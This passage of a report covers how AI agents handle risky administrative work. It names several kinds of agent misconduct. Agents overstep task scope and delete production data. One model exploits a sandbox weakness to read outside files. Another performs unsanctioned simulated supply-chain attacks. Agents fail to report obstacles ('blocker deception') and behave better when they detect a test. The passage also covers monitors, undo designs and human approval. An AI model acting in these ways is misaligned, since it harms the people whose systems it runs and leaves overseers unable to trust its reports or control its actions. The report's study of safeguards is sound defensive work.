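| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

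Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives the range as 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but that counts only runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of its runs and almost never asked.

Vague targets reduced safe successes the most. Among runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the instruction named one unique object, but only 8.6% were when several objects fitted the description equally well. Agents acted almost as often when the possible harm was greater, in 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems compared with 65.5% on contained ones. A company therefore can't count on an agent to be more careful when a mistake could do more harm.

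Agents exceeded the scope of the task most often on shared control planes. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic settings and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% for other kinds of work. Sign-in rules resemble these two groups because one rule can affect everyone. The 77.2% figure is less certain because the paper lists seven tasks in that group in one place and three in another.

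Ji and colleagues recommend agent programs that have a dedicated tool for asking the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own program, Codex, as in OpenCode, and they suspect that such a tool explains the difference. But the model overstepped just as often in Codex and succeeded less, so asking more questions does not seem to be enough to make an agent safer.

These rates come from a deliberately hard test. Only one version in 32 is fully explicit, and the models are smaller or older than the best available in late 2026. One column of the results also can't be right, because the share of runs that left the task undone, added to the safe successes and oversteps, comes to more than 100%. The comparisons between kinds of instruction are more useful than any single rate.

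Agents can also damage correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests this with 365 tasks in which somebody falsely accuses an agent of a mistake. The agent may recognise evidence that its work is sound and still destroy that work. An administrator who wrongly insists that the agent protected the wrong account could cause a lockout this way.

### What developers measure

Anthropic tests whether models take destructive actions in a simulated production system. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% and Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8%. Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database, so a model that fails 8.2% of the time in this test can still cause serious accidents in use. Mythos Preview was also less destructive than Opus 4.6 in a second test, in which models continue recorded programming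 sessions.

Later models did not keep improving on every measure. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's overall tests of behaviour, and Anthropic said that it still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. An outside tester saw the next version, Mythos 5.1, exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity, but also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

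OpenAI's results have also varied between releases. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, although both did so rarely. Two of the accidental deletions of July 2026 involved GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, on an internal benchmark of office tasks in which a model can delete data or share a dashboard too widely. It reported that Astra's rate of unintended outcomes was 89% below that of GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% below that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

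Those percentages are relative, so they don't show how often any model failed. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 10% of tasks, Astra failed in 1.1% and Fable 5.1 in about 4.3%. If Sol failed in 1%, Astra failed in 0.11% and Fable 5.1 in about 0.43%. A company needs the absolute rate to estimate how many accidents to expect.

Astra did worse in simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity so that it could see what the model would attempt. This finding is compatible with the office benchmark result because the tasks were so different. The office benchmark is the better guide for an agent that closes old accounts,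 while the work of an agent that investigates break-ins is closer to AISI's exercises.

OpenAI then withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026). GPT-6.2 followed in November. In its announcement, OpenAI said the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work, but in two tests more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". In access control, an unreported failure can be as harmful as a deletion. If an agent fails to create a replacement emergency account and doesn't report it, people will think they have a spare account.

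Models may also behave better because they detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Astra often mentioned being tested in its reasoning. According to Transformer, Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests provide little information about the model. A developer's benchmark is open to the same doubt unless its tasks look like ordinary work.

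### Access rules written by language models

Language models now almost always write access rules that follow the grammar of the rule language. *Reparo* (2026) tested models on writing rules for 228 software projects, using evidence from each project's files. A validator checked grammar and types and returned error messages so that the model could try again, after which 99% to 100% of the policies were valid.

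After feedback from the validator, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still had eight invalid Cedar statements, all in the same project. Some compared values of incompatible types. The validator found these errors, but its messages did not indicate the right fix.

A grammatically valid Cedar rule can still lock everybody out, for example by forbidding all sign-ins by the small company's emergency accounts. So the researchers also compared each policy's decisions with independently generated answers. An earlier study, *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025), found that models do well on simple requirements but need carefully structured prompts to write precise rules.

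A solver can give a model more useful feedback than a validator can. A validator reports errors such as a comparison of text with a number on line 4, while a solver can show that only one person could make repairs if the sign-in service failed. To measure the benefit, researchers could give the same models the same requests, return only validator messages in half the runs, and add the solver's counterexample in the other half. They would then compare how many policies in each half leave enough administrators with access.

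*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a similar loop for repairing cloud services. An agent writes a repair plan that can contain only seven types of action. A small trusted program checks the plan before it runs and, if it rejects the plan, reports which constraint it broke. The agent gets up to three attempts. This restriction means the company doesn't have to anticipate every dangerous command, but the agent can't make a repair that needs any other type of action.

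Giving an agent higher-level commands may not reduce the damage it does to other people's systems. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) had one model add a customer to a network through interfaces that ranged from raw device commands to high-level requests. The higher-level interfaces made the agent more reliable and cheaper, but did not change how often it caused collateral damage. The agent tended to abandon a task that went wrong, and the network kept customers apart whatever the agent did.

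That pilot used 20 runs per level for the simple task and only four per level when the researchers injected faults. Four runs could all finish without damage even if the true damage rate were about 50%, so the result is a reason to run a larger test.

### How STRATUS undoes failed repairs

Some designs let an agent make a change and take it back if it does not help. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Two agents detect and diagnose the fault and can only read. A third makes changes, and a fourth undoes them. Every repair attempt follows the same steps:

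1. STRATUS saves the current state and measures its severity.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again.
4. If severity has risen, the undo agent reverses every command, newest first. Otherwise the changes stay.

The severity of a state *s* is

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|,

where *A* is the set of active alerts, *V* the broken service promises and *L* the unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. A complete crash has infinite severity.

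Chen and colleagues prove that after any number of repair attempts, the system is never worse than when the repair began. The proof is by induction, like the one for a pre-execution check. A successful attempt ends at or below the starting severity, and an unsuccessful one is undone, which returns the system to its state before the attempt. Unlike the pre-execution check, this test comes after the change, so severity may rise temporarily. In one example, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent empties a faulty machine, then falls to 9. In another, a bad software image raises it from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

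The proof assumes that undo restores the saved state exactly, even after a crash. To make this assumption more realistic, STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a change involves an application's own data or outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

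STRATUS, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, repaired nine of 13 faults in AIOpsLab, a collection of faults in working cloud applications. The next best agent repaired six. On ITBench, a second such collection, STRATUS repaired nine of 18, while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. The ITBench result is less impressive than it looks, because in eight problems STRATUS simply restarted the failing parts one by one. This worked because the artificial faults disappeared on restart, whereas a real configuration error usually would not.

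The best evidence for undo comes from running STRATUS with and without it on the 13 AIOpsLab faults. With a single attempt at each fault, STRATUS repaired two. It repaired three when it could retry but had to continue from the state the failed attempt had left, and nine when it could undo the failed attempt before retrying. Failed repairs seem to make the next repair harder, and undo removes that obstacle. But 13 faults is a small sample, and the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model might succeed more often at the first attempt and gain less from undo.

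The extra attempts took time. STRATUS took about 812 seconds and cost $0.88 per AIOpsLab problem, while the next best agent took 223 seconds and cost $0.21.

### Undo and the access invariant

A repair that locked out administrators would pass every test in this experiment. *Incident-Arena* (2026) explains that a repair passes in AIOpsLab if every service is running afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert has cleared. Neither benchmark tests whether an administrator can sign in. STRATUS's own severity measure doesn't test this either. If the small company's agent disables E2, no alert fires, no customer notices and no machine fails, so severity stays the same and the change becomes permanent.

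The company needs the access invariant as a separate condition that no other improvement can outweigh. If lost administrators were only added to the severity formula, an agent that cleared ten alerts could lock out two people and still lower the total. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction this way, so that the agent's work takes effect only if it completes the task and preserves every invariant.

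The invariant also has to hold at each step within a transaction. Suppose an agent switches off all three administrators' accounts and both emergency accounts, intending to restore them five commands later, but crashes first. The undo agent would have to repair the damage, but the account it signs in with may no longer work either. People can then take over only if enough of them still have access.

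### Later transaction systems

*Cordon* (2026) applies transactions to agents that use several tools. It records an agent's changes as provisional and discards them if the transaction fails. In 15 scripted failures, the median time to reverse the changes was 4.17 milliseconds, which covers only the reversal in a test system. A cloud sign-in service may take minutes to spread a restored rule to all its servers.

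The researchers also ran 45 risky workflows. When Cordon rejected risky transactions outright, the average time per task fell from 25.55 to 23.64 seconds, because Cordon stopped doomed work early. Rejecting them can therefore save computing time, although someone may still have to finish the job another way.

When an action can't be reversed exactly, an agent can compensate for it by taking a new action that offsets it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that first retries a failed step if the fault looks temporary. If that doesn't work, it asks the model for an alternative. As a last resort, it compensates for the completed steps in an order that respects their dependencies. For example, if an agent has created a group and then given it a role, the system withdraws the role before deleting the group. If a compensation fails, a person has to take over.

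Several common actions cannot be undone in any literal sense:

| Action | Why undo fails | Closest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking a password or token | An outsider may already have copied or used it | Replace it and search the logs for misuse |
| Destroying the only copy of an encryption key | Nobody can read the data it protected | Restore another copy of the data, if one exists under a different key |
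| Sending a message | The recipient may have read it and acted | Send a correction |
| Making a payment | The money belongs to somebody else | Ask for a refund |

For these actions, the company has to intervene before the effect occurs. A mail system can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, much as a key service waits before it destroys a key. The hold also delays an agent that needs a reply. Leaks are the hardest case, because the agent may not recognise that a file contains a secret.

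*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, examined 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, or about 6%. It found none that tested whether an agent's effects on outside systems could be rolled back after its authority had ended. People face this problem when they have just disabled an agent and need to reverse its work, perhaps with tools that relied on the agent's own account.

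### Whether people notice a dangerous request

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user before running most commands. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Because most commands are harmless, a high acceptance rate is not alarming in itself, but the company needed to know whether users would notice a harmful command.

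A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

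Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second language model judges each action. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic sells auto mode and has an interest in this result. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most administrators, since nothing in the test environment belonged to them. But the gap is too large for these factors to explain all of it, and the fall from 17% to 5% shows that approval becomes a weaker check as requests accumulate.

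The trial did not cover changes to access rules. Reviewers might do better with those, because an administrator usually knows what E1 is for. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful access change can look like good practice. For example, "Remove two exemptions from the laptop rule" would alarm only somebody who knew which accounts were exempt and why. A useful trial would ask working administrators to review such changes, with and without a line giving the number of people who could still make repairs.

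People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents. Some of them presumably dislike the design rather than see a danger, but they must have read the plan to object. A company might therefore get more careful reviews by asking people to approve each job once, with the consequences stated, and having a program check the individual commands.

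Frequent permission requests also lead people to switch the safeguard off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, and 43% of users of the command-line version have written standing approvals so broad that they allow almost any command. Without an automatic check, these people would have no check on the agent's commands.

Requiring a second reviewer would help only a little at such rates. If two people each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they catch about 25%. Two tired colleagues would probably catch fewer, because they are likely to miss the same commands.

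### The limits of a model as reviewer

An earlier version of Anthropic's automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had taken unwanted initiative, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

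The default rules forbid an agent from disabling logging or editing its own permissions, which corresponds to part of the audit and guard invariants. They also caught a case inside Anthropic where Claude was supposed to grant read-only access to billing but chose a role with full control of the account. Anthropic's published examples of blocked actions do not include locking administrators out.

Other evidence for auto mode is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious, unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack a Claude model succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so there was almost no room for improvement.

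Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice seems hard to reconcile with its own trial, unless requests to approve such changes are rare enough for people to read them carefully. The figures for plans suggest that this is possible.

### What refusal, undo and approval cost

The experiments measure different things, so no single number ranks the three methods.

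| Method | What it achieved | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by a second model (Anthropic) | Stopped 89% of planted commands and 83% of real unwanted actions | Wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions | Misjudges what the user agreed to |
| Undo (Chen and colleagues) | Nine of 13 repairs, compared with three when retrying without undo | About 3.6 times as long as the next best agent | Reverses only harm that it measures |
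| Approval by a person (Anthropic) | Stopped 13.6% of planted commands | A request for each action | Gets worse with repetition |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which are dangerous. At these rates, people who approve each action would stop one or two of the ten, and would spend almost 14 hours doing so at five seconds a request. The model would stop about eight and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions, most of which would need one retry by the agent. Undo would reverse only the dangerous actions that were reversible and produced a symptom in time, and would block nothing in advance.

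Disabling E2 produces no visible symptom, and a tired reviewer could easily approve it. A check that computes *N* would refuse it every time, provided its list of dependencies is right. The experiments with formal rules support this approach, since Omega's policies stopped every attack that Bodea and colleagues had written them to stop. The experiments don't show how often enforcing the access invariant would wrongly block work. A company can estimate this for itself by replaying last year's administrative changes through the check and counting the refusals that its administrators consider mistaken.

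### The missing lockout experiment

None of these experiments tests whether an agent locks administrators out. Ji and colleagues name account lockout as a risk, but none of their 69 tasks involves it. The cloud repair benchmarks check services, and the developers' tests mostly cover lost data and excessive access.

The experiment would be easy to build. Researchers would set up many copies of a small company like the one described here, with administrators, emergency accounts, a log archive and backups. They would give an agent routine work that tempts it to reduce access, such as removing idle accounts, trimming roles or applying the laptop rule everywhere. In matched tasks, the obvious solution would be harmless. A few tasks would require the agent to suspend a stolen account quickly, so that a safeguard that refused everything would not score well.

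Each task would run under four conditions: no safeguard, a check of the five invariants, undo, and human approval. Afterwards the researchers would disable the agent, switch off one component and ask people who had not watched the run to restore access by a deadline. A program could calculate *N* for every run, and people could carry out the recovery in a random sample of runs, which would reveal faults that the program's model leaves out.

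*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and data centres, gives a useful way to score such a test. In its invented example, 20 of 40 network changes are harmful, and the system reverses 18 of the harmful changes and two of the healthy ones. The survey reports this as a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, because an overall reversal rate of 50% would be meaningless. It also recommends separate counts of attempts to bypass the check, violations partway through a change, and recoveries within 60 seconds. A lockout test should report the same measures, with a longer recovery deadline if somebody has to fetch a key.

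Forty runs would be too few, because lockouts are probably rare. If no lockout occurs in 40 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Researchers would need about 300 runs without a lockout to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The tasks should look like ordinary work, so that a model does not behave well merely because it recognises a test. Some human administrators should do the same tasks, so that researchers can compare their lockout rate with the agent's.
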